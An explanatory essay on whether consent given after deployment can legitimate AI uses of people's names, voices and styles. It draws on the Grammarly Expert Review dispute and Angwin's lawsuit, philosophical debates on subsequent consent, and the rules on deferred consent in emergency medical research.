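# Whether consent obtained after deployment can legitimate AI uses of personal identity

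## How AI systems use a person's identity, and when they ask

An identity use is a use of a person's name, voice, face or recognisable style in building, running or selling an AI system. Speech programs reproduce actors' voices, image generators draw people who never posed for them, and chatbots imitate the style of living novelists. Businesses have traditionally asked first. An advertiser who wants an actor on a poster, for example, signs the actor before printing it. AI companies have often launched a product, heard from the people whose identities it uses, and only then offered an opt-out, a licence or a payment. Consent after deployment is agreement that a company obtains after the launch. Whether it can legitimate the use is partly a moral question, about whether the use still wrongs the person, and partly a legal one, about whether the person can still sue. Consent may settle one question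 without settling the other.

One American product went through most of the possible arrangements in seven months.

### Grammarly's Expert Review

Grammarly is a writing assistant that corrects and rewrites text, with 40 million daily users by its own count. Its owner, a San Francisco company, renamed itself Superhuman in October 2025. On 18 August 2025, Grammarly announced eight "agents", each a program for one writing task. One of them, Expert Review, would offer subject-matter expertise and feedback suited to the user's field. Nothing in the announcement indicated that the feature would use real people's names.

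The names were the most visible part of the tool. Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist, describes how it worked in her *Class Action Complaint* (2026). When a user submitted a text, the program displayed messages that it was reading the piece and looking for experts to review it. It then showed the line "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a summary of her career. Short comments, such as "Sharpen the opening", appeared under her name beside particular passages. Clicking opened a longer suggestion, labeled as "inspired" by her, and another button inserted sample wording into the user's text.

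Kirchner, in *After criticism*, a report for the German news site heise online, found that free accounts could also run Expert Review, which Angwin describes as a service for customers who paid $12 a month. After a few free demonstrations, however, users needed the paid plan to see and insert the suggested wording, so the names also served to entice people to subscribe. Kirchner found German-speaking "experts" in the tool too, including the journalist Wolf Schneider, who died in 2022.

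The most detailed hands-on account comes from Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer and whose own name was in the tool. For *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will and I hate it*, he pasted in a colleague's draft about a protest at OpenAI. A comment under the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, recommended opening with sensory imagery and cited Carreyrou's book as the inspiration. Another, under the name of the journalist Kara Swisher, proposed a narrative digression. Newton knows Swisher's real editing, which is blunt and funny, and saw no resemblance. Swisher's name appeared in blue next to the text, with nothing beside it to show that a machine had written the advice. A disclaimer stating that references to experts were "for informational purposes only" and implied no affiliation or endorsement appeared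 a few hundred words down a support page.

Bad advice given under a real person's name can do separate harm. Angwin cited a suggestion to replace a factual sentence with a story about a made-up person, which for a reporter is fabrication. She wrote that it could end her career.

The tool had been public since August 2025, but most of the people named seem not to have known about it until March 2026, when The Verge reported that its own editor-in-chief and other staff were among the "experts". Newton found out from that report, and Angwin found out from Newton.

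Superhuman's first defence was that the material was public. Alex Gay, a vice president, told The Verge that the experts appeared "because their published works are publicly available and widely cited", a remark repeated in TechCrunch's *Grammarly's 'expert review' is just missing the actual experts*. Public availability is a good reason to quote somebody but a much weaker reason to write new advice and put that person's name on it, since nobody can learn from Carreyrou's book what he would say about a stranger's draft.

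On 9 March the company told Newton that experts could opt out by writing to a dedicated email address, and that it wanted them to have greater control over the use of their names. Engadget's *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers* pointed out that the dead could not write in, and neither could living people who had not heard of the tool. Even those who had heard of it could not easily check whether it used their names, because users could not pick a reviewer by name. Kaitlyn Tiffany of The Atlantic, whom The Verge had found in the tool, pasted in her own articles and some fake ones but never got herself as a reviewer, according to an extract in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*. In *An open letter to Grammarly and other plagiarists, thieves and slop merchants*, published on 10 March, the writer Maureen Ryan (2026)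 objected to the whole arrangement, complaining that it left it to the people harmed to put a stop to it.

The opt-out lasted about two days. On 11 March Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, announced on LinkedIn that the company was disabling Expert Review. He wrote that the company "fell short", apologised, and described a redesign in which "experts choose to participate, shape how their knowledge is represented" and control their own business model. *The inadequacy of Grammarly's apology*, a blog post that reprints the statement in full, faults Mehrotra for never acknowledging that using the names without permission was wrong, and for offering nothing to the people whose names the company had already used. Judging by the statement, the second complaint is fair, because all of Mehrotra's promises were about the future.

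Angwin filed her lawsuit the same day in federal court in New York. She sued for herself and for everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review had used without consent, a group she estimates at several hundred or more. Three of her four claims rest on the right of publicity, the legal right to control commercial use of one's name, voice or likeness. She brings them under New York and California laws that require consent before such a use. The fourth is unjust enrichment, the claim that Superhuman should hand over money it made at other people's expense. She alleges that Superhuman neither asked the experts nor told them. Mehrotra said in a statement to The Atlantic that the claims are "without merit" and that the company would fight them.

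Authors Alliance, a non-profit that represents writers who want their work to circulate widely, thinks Angwin has a good chance. Its *Will the Grammarly Lawsuit Show Us Yet Another Area Where Existing Law is Enough?* (2026) goes through the elements of the California common-law claim: the company used her real name and reputation, it did so in a commercial product, most if not all of the writers had not agreed, and the injury could be to reputation or to the market value of an endorsement. Superhuman's best argument is probably that the disclaimer and the word "inspired" make each name a reference rather than an endorsement. J. W. Brewer, commenting on the Language Log post, noted that "inspired by" conventionally signals that the named person did not authorise the thing, though it is unclear how many Grammarly users would have read it that way. Law360's case-tracking page, *Angwin v. Superhuman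 Platform, Inc* (2026), lists John G. Koeltl as the judge and shows the March filing but no ruling or settlement, so Angwin's account of the company's conduct remains an allegation.

Grammarly (2025) still announces eight agents in the copy of the launch release on its website, but the list that follows has seven and is missing Expert Review.

### Name, voice and face, and style

Expert Review used people's names but not their voices or faces. If Newton's test is typical, it hardly used their styles either, because the comments read like generic advice. A person's claim to control the use of their identity differs for name, voice, face and style.

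A name identifies one person, at least when a career summary follows it. The characteristic harm is false attribution, in which the public credits or blames people for words they never wrote. Angwin's complaint includes the case of a student who follows advice falsely attributed to Angwin, gets a bad grade and thinks less of her.

A digital replica is a computer-made version of a real person's voice or appearance. Companies can make replicas that pass for the original. A replica can do harm even if it doesn't name the person, because listeners may recognise the voice, and it can take work the person would otherwise have done.

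People acquire a style of writing, drawing or singing largely by imitating one another, which makes ownership of a style hard to defend. Brewer gives the example of a service that edits documents to follow the rules in Strunk and White's American style manual. Somebody could lawfully sell it without permission from the two men's heirs, because Strunk and White never owned their rules as property. The argument is strongest for rules that an author set down for others to follow. It is weaker for a program that imitates one living novelist for readers who would otherwise buy that novelist's books, which is what worries the Authors Guild, the American writers' organisation. The Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* calls such imitations a severe threat to the profession, and holds that the injury is far worse when a company takes the writer's name as well as the work.

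American law roughly follows these differences. Copyright protects particular works but lets others use an author's general manner. The right of publicity protects the person. It grew out of cases like that of Abigail Roberson, who sued in New York at the start of the twentieth century after a milling company put her portrait on advertising posters without asking her. The statutes that Angwin invokes cover names, voices and likenesses but don't mention style. They also vary considerably by state. In an essay excerpted in FlowingData's *why sue grammarly* (2026), Angwin notes that some states restrict the right to advertising and some to celebrities. Federal law also has a gap in protecting names. The proposed NO FAKES Act would prohibit AI-generated digital replicas without consent, and the Authors Guild has asked for express protection of authors' names alongside it.

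The boundaries of what counts as a person's identity are not sharp. In *White v. Samsung Electronics*, a case that Authors Alliance cites, a robot dressed to look like the game-show presenter Vanna White counted as a use of her identity, though it had neither her face nor her name. A sufficiently distinctive style might count for similar reasons, and a singer's style is hard to separate from their voice. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports a proposed class action in Massachusetts in which Isbell, a Grammy-winning musician, and several others accuse Suno, a maker of AI music generators, of extracting and exploiting their identifying attributes.

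The difference matters for consent because consent has legal effect only where the person had a right to refuse. A writer who licenses her style after deployment may give the company very little legal permission that it didn't already have. Her consent may still matter morally, and it also matters legally if the licence includes her name.

### Training, inference and sale

An AI system can involve a person's identity at three stages. In training, a company adjusts a model's internal parameters using text, recordings or images, which may include a person's work or voice. At inference, when the trained model is run to produce output, a user's prompt or the product's design may direct the model towards a particular person. The company may then publish or sell the output with a name attached or with a recognisable voice or face.

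In Expert Review, different companies carried out these steps. Mehrotra wrote that the agent drew on "publicly available information from third-party LLMs", meaning large language models that other firms had trained. The Authors Guild identifies them as OpenAI's GPT models and says that OpenAI, like its competitors, trained its models on books from pirate sites. Superhuman's program selected the names, generated advice to go with them, and showed the result to customers. Angwin, however, alleges that Grammarly itself analysed her published work and drew conclusions about what she would advise. If Mehrotra is right, Angwin's consent to Superhuman could cover the use of her name but not the training, because Superhuman did not do the training.

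Casey Newton points out that anyone can paste a draft into an ordinary chatbot and ask it to edit the way he would. The chatbot will comply without his permission, without paying him, and without even a disclaimer that he was not involved. Newton still thinks Expert Review was worse, though by less than he would like, because Grammarly took an ability that every large language model has, drew up a list of real people, and charged a subscription for it. He does not dwell on another difference, which is that a chatbot's user chooses the name and knows that the chatbot is imitating, whereas Grammarly's program chose the names and showed them in a layout that Angwin says the company designed to make customers believe the experts were involved.

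Eckert Seamans' *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (2026), a law firm's summary of an article on the case, places much of the legal risk in product design and in how a company presents outputs, and less in training. Newton says Grammarly "just had the bad manners to put my name on it." Removing his name would not answer his deeper objection, which is that most of his published work already appears to be inside the models, shaping what they write in ways he never agreed to.

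An AI system can also use information about a person at inference without the public ever seeing that person's name. The August 2025 release described another agent, AI Grader, that would use publicly available information about a student's instructor to estimate the grade an essay might get. Whether that counts as using the instructor's identity depends on how closely the agent is meant to stand in for the instructor. Either way, the instructor would have little chance of noticing.

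The three points also differ in what remains after the company stops using a person's identity. Superhuman could remove the names in a day, but it could not take back comments that users had already worked into their essays and reports, and it had no control over the training of somebody else's model.

### Opt-in, opt-out and subsequent consent

Two facts define a consent arrangement: when the company asks, and what it does if the person says nothing.

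Under opt-in, a company does not use a person's identity until that person agrees. Anyone who does not respond is left out, so a person who never sees the request loses only the chance to take part.

Opt-out means that the use goes ahead unless the person says no. A company may announce the choice before the use starts, so that an attentive person can avoid the use altogether, or months afterward, as Superhuman did.

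Subsequent consent is consent that a person gives after the use it concerns has begun or ended. The person actually agrees, knowing at least roughly what happened, and the only thing out of order is the timing. Someone who does not answer has neither approved the use nor given up any complaint about it.

Opt-out and subsequent consent are easy to confused because a company can offer both after launch in the same apologetic email. Superhuman's opt-out address for experts could collect only refusals, so if five hundred people had ignored it, the company would still have had no consents. The experts' silence during the previous seven months, from August to March, isn't evidence of consent either, because on Angwin's account nobody had told them their identities were being used.

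Experts would have to opt in to Mehrotra's redesign. Ann Handley, a marketing writer whose name Grammarly had also used, replied with some interest and a warning. As she sees it, writers must choose between letting companies use their work without pay and becoming irrelevant, and Grammarly could build a real partnership only if it stopped taking first and apologising later. Her worry applies to consent given after deployment, because someone who agrees then knows that the company had already gone ahead without her agreement, and may suspect that it or a competitor would do so again.

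### Past, continuing and new use

Suppose Angwin had accepted the invitation in April 2026 and Superhuman had switched the old tool back on. The comments the tool had issued under her name since August would be past use, meaning use before she agreed. More comments of the same kind after April would be continuing use. If Superhuman then built an agent that gave advice she had checked, in a synthetic copy of her voice, that would be new use, meaning use of a different kind.

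The line between continuing and new use can blur. A company may switch to a better model or extend an English product to German, and the person who consented may or may not recognise the result as what she agreed to. Training also blurs the line between past and continuing use. A company can run a model for years after training it, so the training is over but still affects every answer.

The two sides in the Grammarly dispute mostly addressed different parts of the question. Angwin seeks money for what the company has already done and an order barring it from doing more, and her proposed class covers uses up to the date of judgment. Mehrotra's offer to experts concerned only products that did not yet exist.

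Whether later consent can legitimate an identity use is therefore three questions. Can consent apply retroactively, so that an earlier use counts as permitted when it happened, or can it at most work as a release, a promise not to sue over that use? Does consent make a continuing use acceptable from that day on, even though the product, and perhaps the model underneath it, were built without it? And can consent to an existing use also cover a new one, or must the company ask again?

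## Can a later yes change whether an earlier act was wrong?

Consent can turn an act that would wrong somebody into one that doesn't. In *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, Angela Sun (2025) gives the example of a hairdresser, who wrongs a customer by cutting their hair unless the customer agrees to it. Hyams (2011), in *When Consent Doesn't Work*, explains the difference as a change in rights, in which the customer waives her right that others leave her hair alone and the hairdresser gains a liberty to cut it. According to Schaber (2025), in *Giving Consent*, people who consent sometimes give permission or make it so that the other party does not wrong them.

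A yes has this effect only if the person knows roughly what she is agreeing to, is competent to decide, and is not being coerced. Philosophers argue about how much information and freedom this takes, but they accept that a yes given beforehand can have this effect. They disagree about whether a yes can still have it once the act is over and the person can no longer prevent it.

### From parents to research subjects

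The modern debate started with Gerald Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism*, which asks what entitles parents to restrict children for their own good. Children often judge their own interests badly, so he thinks parents may, and sometimes must, step in. But this authority is limited, because parents are betting that the child will eventually recognise that the restrictions were wise, and what counts is what the child "will come to welcome". Dworkin calls this "future-oriented consent" and discusses it only briefly. For adults, he asks instead whether fully rational people would agree in advance to certain restrictions, much as they buy insurance.

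The test for adults is a form of hypothetical consent, because nobody actually says yes. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch defends hypothetical consent against the charge that it can make no moral difference by separating two things people want from autonomy: sovereignty (roughly, having the final say) and non-alienation (roughly, living in a way that fits one's own deep commitments). The distinction also helps with later consent. A writer who comes to like an AI tool that bears her name can truthfully say that it fits her values, but she still didn't have the final say on whether to launch it.

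Rosemary Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) made actual consent the foundation of a full theory. Her condition appears in Donald Van De Veer's critical reply, *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979). Interference meets this condition if the subject explicitly consented beforehand, explicitly consents afterwards, or is disposed to consent once she is asked or given relevant information. The last option covers people who are never asked. It seems humane when a parent relies on it, but a company with several hundred writers' names in a product could use it to claim the consent of anyone who, by its own estimate, would have said yes.

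Dworkin and Carter were writing about interference meant to benefit the person. Their arguments need a further step to apply to Superhuman, which put writers' names into Expert Review to improve a subscription product. Eric Chwang takes that step in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009), written when philosophers regarded the idea, in his words, as "dead in the water". He thinks Dworkin had no need to confine it to parents, and he wants later consent to cover clinical research in emergencies, which may do more for future patients than for the subject. If it does, researchers can appeal to what the subject actually said rather than to her own good or a guess about what she would have said.

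### Consent as not minding

Van De Veer objected that later consent makes no sense. If people hold a right until they give it up, a patient who gives it up on Thursday still held it on Monday, when the doctor acted. He found it "surpassingly mysterious" how the later decision could remove the earlier right, and wondered whether defenders had to believe in causes that work backwards in time.

Chwang thinks critics were wrong to take the attitude involved in consent to be gratitude, because gratitude involves wanting the thing and consent needn't. A man can agree to eat at his friend's favourite restaurant while wishing they were going to his own. Wanting something also doesn't amount to consenting to it. In Van De Veer's example, thugs knock a traveller out, so he misses a plane that then explodes. He is glad he missed it but can still reasonably demand compensation from the thugs. Chwang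 adds the example of a prankster who throws somebody's bag into a river when, unknown to them both, a poisonous scorpion has just crawled inside.

Chwang concludes that consent requires the person not to mind the act. In practice, this means she gives up her right to press charges or demand compensation for it, though she may still wish it had never happened. His example is a graduate student who cited a draft of his article in a dissertation and only then asked permission. Chwang had no wish for the citation, but he didn't mind it and told the student so. He adds in a footnote that having no attitude at all is different from not minding. The silence of people who have never heard of a use therefore can't be read as consent.

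If consenting to something means not minding it, consent after the fact is much less puzzling, since people can stop minding things that have already happened. Chwang claims that this same attitude gives prior consent its force, so it should have the same effect on an act whether it comes before or after. For each objection to later consent, he looks for a matching problem with prior consent and argues that anyone who tolerates the problem in one case should tolerate it in the other.

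### Death, brainwashing and changes of mind

Van De Veer also raised the problem of bad luck. Suppose a doctor acts expecting the patient to approve later, but lightning kills the patient the next day. The approval never comes, so whether the doctor acted rightly seems to depend on an accident. Chwang replies that luck can also undermine prior consent. If someone tricks a surgeon into thinking that a patient has agreed when she has refused, the surgeon operates without her consent but with every reason to believe he has it. He lacked permission if we judge him by the facts, but did nothing wrong if we judge him by his evidence. The same is true of the doctor whose patient died, so a critic who judges the surgeon by his evidence and the doctor by the facts is applying a double standard.

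That seems right, but it creates a problem for Chwang. He accepts that if we judge people by their evidence, "strictly speaking, consent conveys no power at all", because the justified expectation of consent is what makes the act permissible. In that case the patient's actual yes a week later adds nothing. The later yes affects the earlier act only if we judge by the facts, and then the doctor cannot know, when he acts, whether he is doing wrong. Chwang compares this to a borrower who can get a loan today because of a future repayment. But a bank lends on what it currently believes about the borrower, and Chwang grants in a footnote that someone who judges by evidence would say so.

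The person who acted may also cause the later approval. A mad scientist might brainwash bystanders into approving whatever he has done to them, and a cult can raise children who will later endorse its restrictions. Chwang thinks any view the victim held before the brainwashing should outweigh the implanted one. The cult's children had no earlier view, so in their case he looks at how the approval arose and discounts it if it bypassed their own reasoning. Prior consent produced by brainwashing would be just as worthless, so he sees no special problem for later consent. He leaves open how to distinguish good causes of approval from bad ones.

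A company that asks in advance also has a motive to persuade, but the person can prevent the use by doing nothing. A company that has already used her identity can clear itself of wrongdoing only by getting her approval, and the use continues while it tries.

Tziporah Kasachkoff asked how many times a person may change her mind. If a patient approves of an operation in spring and regrets it in autumn, did the surgeon wrong her? Chwang points out that people also change their minds before operations, and that their latest decision isn't always the one to follow. A patient might refuse while sober the day before an operation and agree while drunk a minute before it. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, proposed following the most voluntary decision, and perhaps the earlier one if two are equally voluntary. Chwang doubts that this works in every case, and claims only that everyone needs some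 way to choose between conflicting decisions.

He admits that the problem becomes more burdensome once later opinions count, and it seems to become much more so. Dithering before an act ends, at the latest, when the act is over, but later consent has no deadline. Unless some rule makes one opinion decisive, a surgeon's conduct on a particular Monday could keep changing between right and wrong for as long as the patient lives.

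### Don Juan and the unwanted nose job

The most serious objection in Chwang's article is that Don Juan surely commits rape when he has sex with women who refuse him, even if he has good reason to believe they will change their attitude afterwards, and whatever they come to feel. Chwang suspects that readers are picturing women who are glad afterwards, which would be gratitude rather than consent. He suggests that if the woman never welcomed the encounter, even in retrospect, but does not mind it, then Don Juan was arguably permitted to act as he did. Few readers will accept that, and Chwang's argument doesn't depend on it.

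Chwang's other answer grants that Don Juan acts wrongly and explains this by a special rule for sex, under which refusal usually outweighs agreement given at another time. Under the same rule, Don Juan also acts wrongly if the woman agreed yesterday and refuses now, and nobody concludes from that case that prior consent is worthless. By contrast, Chwang thinks that someone who agrees to sell his Beatles albums for $50 tomorrow and then changes his mind has a weaker claim to protection.

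The rule about refusal is plausible but hard to confine to sex. Sun describes a woman named Jessica who told her boyfriend, before a canyon swing, to push her if she couldn't jump. On the edge of the cliff she begged him not to, and he pushed her. Sun holds that he wronged her, though she had agreed earlier and was glad afterwards. If refusal matters this much for cliffs as well as for sex, it probably also matters a lot when a company clones an actor's voice after the actor refuses.

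Sun's main case against Chwang also involves a refusal. A man with a broken nose agrees to surgery that will restore its function and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does the cosmetic work anyway. The man wakes up, loves his new nose and presses no charges. Sun says the surgeon has still seriously wronged him. In a second version, the man wakes up upset, though not enough to press charges, and stops minding after a few years. On Chwang's account, the surgeon would then have done nothing wrong, which Sun finds implausible. She thinks that whether the surgeon had consent can't depend on how the patient feels afterwards.

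Chwang could reply that the patient's clear refusal outweighs his later indifference. A fairer test would be a patient whom the surgeon never asked about cosmetic work, which is also closer to Expert Review, where nobody had asked the writers. Even if this patient lets the matter go, the surgeon still seems to have wronged him by deciding for him instead of asking. The graduate student who cited Chwang's draft without asking seems to have done hardly any wrong, but that act is at worst discourteous, so Chwang's best example may show only that people readily overlook small things.

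*Consent, uptake, and wronging* (2025) gives another reason to think that timing matters. It argues that the duty to get consent requires people to treat consent as a constraint when deciding what to do. Someone who goes ahead without recognising that the other person has consented breaks this duty, even though the consent was given. On this account, later consent comes too late because it did not exist to constrain the decision. Most philosophers who write about consent reject such a condition, as the article acknowledges.

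Sun limits her argument to high-stakes consent over people's bodies, and thinks the norms for property may well differ. A program that puts a writer's name on a comment doesn't touch her body. But the nose case depends on who decided and when, and a company can also take that decision away from someone by using their name, voice or face. This matters more in some cases than in others. A synthetic sexual image made from somebody's face comes very close to the cases for which Chwang wants a special rule, while a false byline on an editing tip is less serious. If a company copies only a writer's style, the question may not arise, since the writer may have had no right to refuse.

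### Why criminal courts refuse it

Criminal courts agree with Sun. Jonathan Witmer-Rich (2011), in *It's Good to be Autonomous*, finds that American and British courts give consent after the fact no weight, not even to reduce a completed offence to an attempted one. A Vermont court wrote in 1860 that it had never been a legal excuse for rape that "the woman consented after the fact". The legal scholar Peter Westen cites three nineteenth-century cases, all about men who began sex with sleeping women, as examples of courts accepting later consent. Witmer-Rich disagrees after reading the judgments, because two rest on an old rule about consent obtained by impersonating a woman's husband and the third rests on the wording of an Iowa statute.

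The 1908 Georgia case *Holsey v. State* comes closer to an exception. The defendant had ridden a mule without its owner's consent. The owner gave him the choice between a whipping and paying for the animal, and he paid, but the state prosecuted him anyway. The appeal court overturned the conviction because the owner had given what it called "ex post facto consent". It limited the ruling to purely private wrongs against property. Witmer-Rich thinks the offence was really a civil one that had been included in the penal code.

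Using someone's name without permission is also largely a private wrong, so *Holsey*, the mule case, may be a better guide to identity use than the rape cases. But the owner in *Holsey* took payment and dropped the matter, which settled the complaint without showing that the defendant had been entitled to ride the mule. Civil law has other doctrines that deal with later consent, including ratification.

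Witmer-Rich mainly asks why courts refuse to accept later consent. John Stuart Mill argued that society should respect people's choices because people are the best judges of their own interests. If that were the whole reason, courts ought to welcome later consent, since people can judge an event's effect on them better afterwards, just as they can judge a film better after seeing it. Feinberg held instead that a person has sovereignty over her own life, much as a state has over its territory. Joseph Raz held that directing one's own life is part of a good life, which governments should promote. On both Feinberg's and Raz's views, consent matters because a person uses it to decide what happens to her, and someone who approves afterwards decides nothing about the event. Witmer-Rich concludes that anyone who accepts Mill's explanation has to give later consent some weight.

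Mill's reasoning is probably the best argument for later consent to AI products. A writer who agrees before launch to an AI editor under her name is guessing what it will be like. After six months, she can read what it has been telling people. If the point of asking her is to find out whether the product serves her interests, her later answer is better informed. Still, a company could get most of that benefit by showing her a private trial version before launch and asking her then.

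### Permission, waiver, forgiveness and gratitude

A person who tells a company afterwards that she is fine with what it did might mean any of four things, each with a different effect. She might be giving permission, which cancels the company's duty not to do something. She might be waiving a claim, which means giving up her right to compensation for something it has done; the legal form of this is a release. She might be forgiving the company, which means letting go of her resentment while still holding that it treated her badly. Or she might be grateful, perhaps because having her name on the tool brought her readers. As the scorpion in the bag shows, she can be grateful and still want compensation.

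Chwang wonders whether his "not minding" is simply forgiveness. He isn't sure, because he has a weak intuition that forgiving someone rules out suing them, yet a man might forgive his treacherous brother and still take him to court. Either way, forgiveness fits Chwang's purpose badly, because there is nothing to forgive unless somebody did wrong. Similarly, when a lender forgives a debt, the borrower no longer has to pay, but he did owe the money.

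The same difficulty affects Chwang's main definition. A person who gives up the right to demand compensation for a past act is waiving a claim, and she has a claim to waive only if the other party owed her something. Chwang could answer that prior consent is also a waiver, made in advance, of a claim that would otherwise arise. That is partly right, but prior consent also lets the person prevent the act by refusing, and tells the other party, before he acts, that he may proceed. A later yes can waive the claim but can't do either of these things. So Chwang's comparison between prior and later consent shows that people can waive claims before or after the event, which his critics needn't deny, but not that they can give permission afterwards.

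A writer might decide not to sue because a lawsuit would cost more than it would bring, and sign a release without payment to be rid of the matter. In Chwang's practical sense, she no longer minds. If his account were right, the company would never have wronged her, but she doesn't think that, and it isn't a natural description of what happened. Chwang could say that she does mind and has merely given up. But then not minding must involve more than giving up the claim, and he doesn't explain in his article what else it involves.

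The difference between waiving a claim and making the earlier use permissible matters even if nobody will sue. If the earlier use was wrong and the writer has waived her claim, the company still owes her an apology, other people can still fairly criticise it, and it has a reason not to do it again. None of this follows if her yes made the earlier use permissible.

### A named AI editor over 400 days

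Suppose that on day 0 a company launches an AI editor that comments on users' drafts under a columnist's name, without asking her. She hears about it on day 190, and on day 200 she tells the company she doesn't mind and it may continue. The tool runs unchanged until day 400. Days 0 to 200 are past use, and days 200 to 400 are continuing use.

| View | Days 0 to 200 | Days 200 to 400 |
|---|---|---|
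| Chwang, judging by the facts | Permissible, because she came not to mind | Permissible |
| Chwang, judging by the evidence | Permissible only if the company had good reason on day 0 to expect her yes; her actual yes adds nothing | Permissible |
| Sun, extended from bodies to names | Wrong, even if she never complains | Permissible until she withdraws |
| *Consent, uptake, and wronging* | Wrong, because no consent guided the company's decision | Permissible if the company is acting on her yes |
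| Mill's reasoning, as Witmer-Rich presents it | Her later judgement counts in the company's favour | Permissible |
| Feinberg's or Raz's reasoning | Wrong, because she had no say in it | Permissible |

All of these views allow the use after day 200, because her yes is ordinary prior consent for that use. It makes no difference that the company built the tool without her consent. The views differ on the first 200 days, and Chwang's own answer depends on which way of judging he adopts.

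Sun's and Chwang's views are closer if the columnist asks for back pay. Say the company offers her $1,000 a month from day 200, and she wants the same rate for the earlier period. Sun can say that the columnist is claiming compensation for a wrong. Chwang would have to say that the columnist minds the earlier use, so her yes covered only the future. They disagree only if she asks for nothing. Permission to continue doesn't include a release for past use, so a company that wants both has to ask for both.

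Whether her yes on day 200 is valid is a separate question. Hyams describes somebody who pushes you down a hole and then has you agree to pay a million pounds for a rope. Your consent seems invalid, because his wrongdoing left you without a decent alternative. The columnist has a decent alternative if she can refuse, have her name removed by that evening and keep her claims for the first 200 days. She doesn't if the company tells her that the editor will go on using her name whether or not she signs, and that only people who sign will get paid.

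The columnist also needs information. One of Hyams's disputed cases is a company that sells maize seed without telling farmers that the crop will ruin their land within five years. The company behind the AI editor knows how many drafts the tool has marked in her name and what it wrote on them. Unless the company tells her, she has little idea what she would be waiving.

Her yes may also leave it unclear what the company can do with material it already has. *Consent verification monitoring* (2022) formally models consent to data use. In its model, a non-retroactive grant covers data collected from that day onwards, and a retroactive grant covers earlier data too. If the columnist's yes is non-retroactive, the editor may draw on her future columns but not on a profile the company compiled of her before day 200. "Retroactive" here describes which data the consent covers, so she could let the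 company go on using the old profile without conceding that it had any right to compile it.

### Launching because most people would agree

Suppose a company puts 500 writers' names into a tool because it believes, on good evidence, that 80 per cent of them would agree. If Chwang judges by the facts, the company wrongs the 100 writers who object but not the 400 who later say they don't mind, though it cannot tell on launch day who is in which group. If he judges by the evidence, the company has the same 80 per cent expectation about every writer. If that is high enough, it wrongs nobody, including the 100 who are furious; otherwise, it acts wrongly towards all 500. Chwang says that an expectation must reach some appropriate threshold but doesn't set one. He allows that expectations of later consent may often fall short of it.

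Chwang's example of a safe prediction is Mill's officer, who seizes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. The man will almost certainly approve, but the officer also has no chance to ask. According to the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, a discussion of Mill, the man's ignorance justifies only a temporary restriction, and only if there is no time to warn him. A software company preparing a launch can send 500 emails asking for consent. Chwang's definition of consent does not require that asking be impossible, and without some such requirement, a forecast would do as well as an answer even when asking is easy.

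Failing to ask is also evidence against the forecast. A company confident that nearly everyone would agree would lose little by asking, so one that prefers not to ask probably expects a fair number of refusals or higher prices. Chwang himself warns against agents who irresponsibly substitute their own judgement of how much a person suffers for that person's. The company is badly placed to judge this, since it profits if the answer is "not much". If Superhuman had predicted general approval, the writers who spoke out would mostly have proved it wrong, although those who stayed silent may have minded less.

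For some of the names, there could be no later consent to forecast. Wolf Schneider had died before Expert Review launched, so, as in Van De Veer's lightning example, he could not consent afterward. The company could only have guessed what he would have said. Such a guess is hypothetical consent, which Chwang had hoped real later consent would make unnecessary.

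## Emergency medical research, where consent afterwards is accepted

A patient in cardiac arrest can't answer questions, and treatment may work only if it starts within minutes, so doctors who test emergency treatments are often in the position of Mill's officer at the unsafe bridge. *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting*, a systematic review, cites a British intensive-care trial in which only 2.6 per cent of the subjects could give informed consent. If researchers could study only patients who agree beforehand, doctors would have to keep using unproven treatments on the rest.

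Several countries therefore let researchers enrol such patients first and ask for consent later, a practice known as deferred consent or research without prior consent. Fost and Robinson first described it in 1980, according to *How experience makes a difference*, a study of practitioners' views on emergency trials in children. Chwang hoped his theory of later consent would justify this research.

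### Enrolling first and asking later

*Informed consent in critically ill adults participating to a randomized trial* (Guinchard, Warpelin‐Decrausaz and colleagues, 2020) describes how the consent procedure worked in CERTA, a Swiss trial in patients with impaired consciousness. The trial compared a continuous recording of brain activity over 30 to 48 hours with two 20-minute recordings, to find out which group of patients was more likely to be alive six months later.

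Before each enrolment, a physician not involved in the trial signed a statement on the patient's behalf. The researchers also had to look for any sign that the patient had objected to taking part in research. They then randomly assigned the patient to one kind of recording. If the patient still could not make decisions after about a week, the researchers asked a relative or legal representative for consent. They asked patients who recovered at any point in the six months to decide for themselves. If the patient or representative refused, the researchers destroyed all the data they had collected.

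The ethics commission had also agreed in advance that the data could be kept without anybody's consent in some cases, for example if the patient died before the researchers could ask, or if relatives never replied to repeated requests.

The recordings had ended by the third day, so relatives who were asked after a week could no longer prevent them. They could decide only whether the researchers could use the data.

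### The American and European rules

American law does not recognize deferred consent. In 1993 HHS, the American health department, told research institutions that some of them were using a procedure called "deferred consent" or "ratification", and warned that anything other than consent obtained in advance would "fail to constitute informed consent". Three years later the Food and Drug Administration created an exception that lets researchers go ahead without consent, the current text of which is in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. The EU's clinical trials law, *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, does allow consent afterwards, under conditions listed in its chapter *Protection of Subjects and Informed Consent*.

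| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Life-threatening condition for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory | Sudden life-threatening or other serious condition, and a trial that only an emergency makes possible |
| Obstacle to asking | The patient can't consent, there is no time to get a representative's consent, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely patients beforehand | The patient can't consent, and there is no time to inform and ask a representative |
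| Benefit and risk | Prospect of direct benefit to the patient, with reasonable risks | Scientific grounds to expect direct benefit, with minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment |
| Objections | If researchers can reach a relative in time, the relative may object | The investigator must certify that they know of no earlier objection by the patient |
| Afterwards | Researchers must inform the patient, who may leave without penalty | Researchers must seek consent to continue |
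| Data after refusal | Stays in the trial | The patient may object to its use |

The American rule also requires considerable outside scrutiny. An ethics board must approve the trial, with the agreement of a physician who isn't taking part in it. Researchers must consult representatives of the communities the patients will come from, and publicise the trial's risks before it starts and its results afterwards. An independent committee monitors the data.

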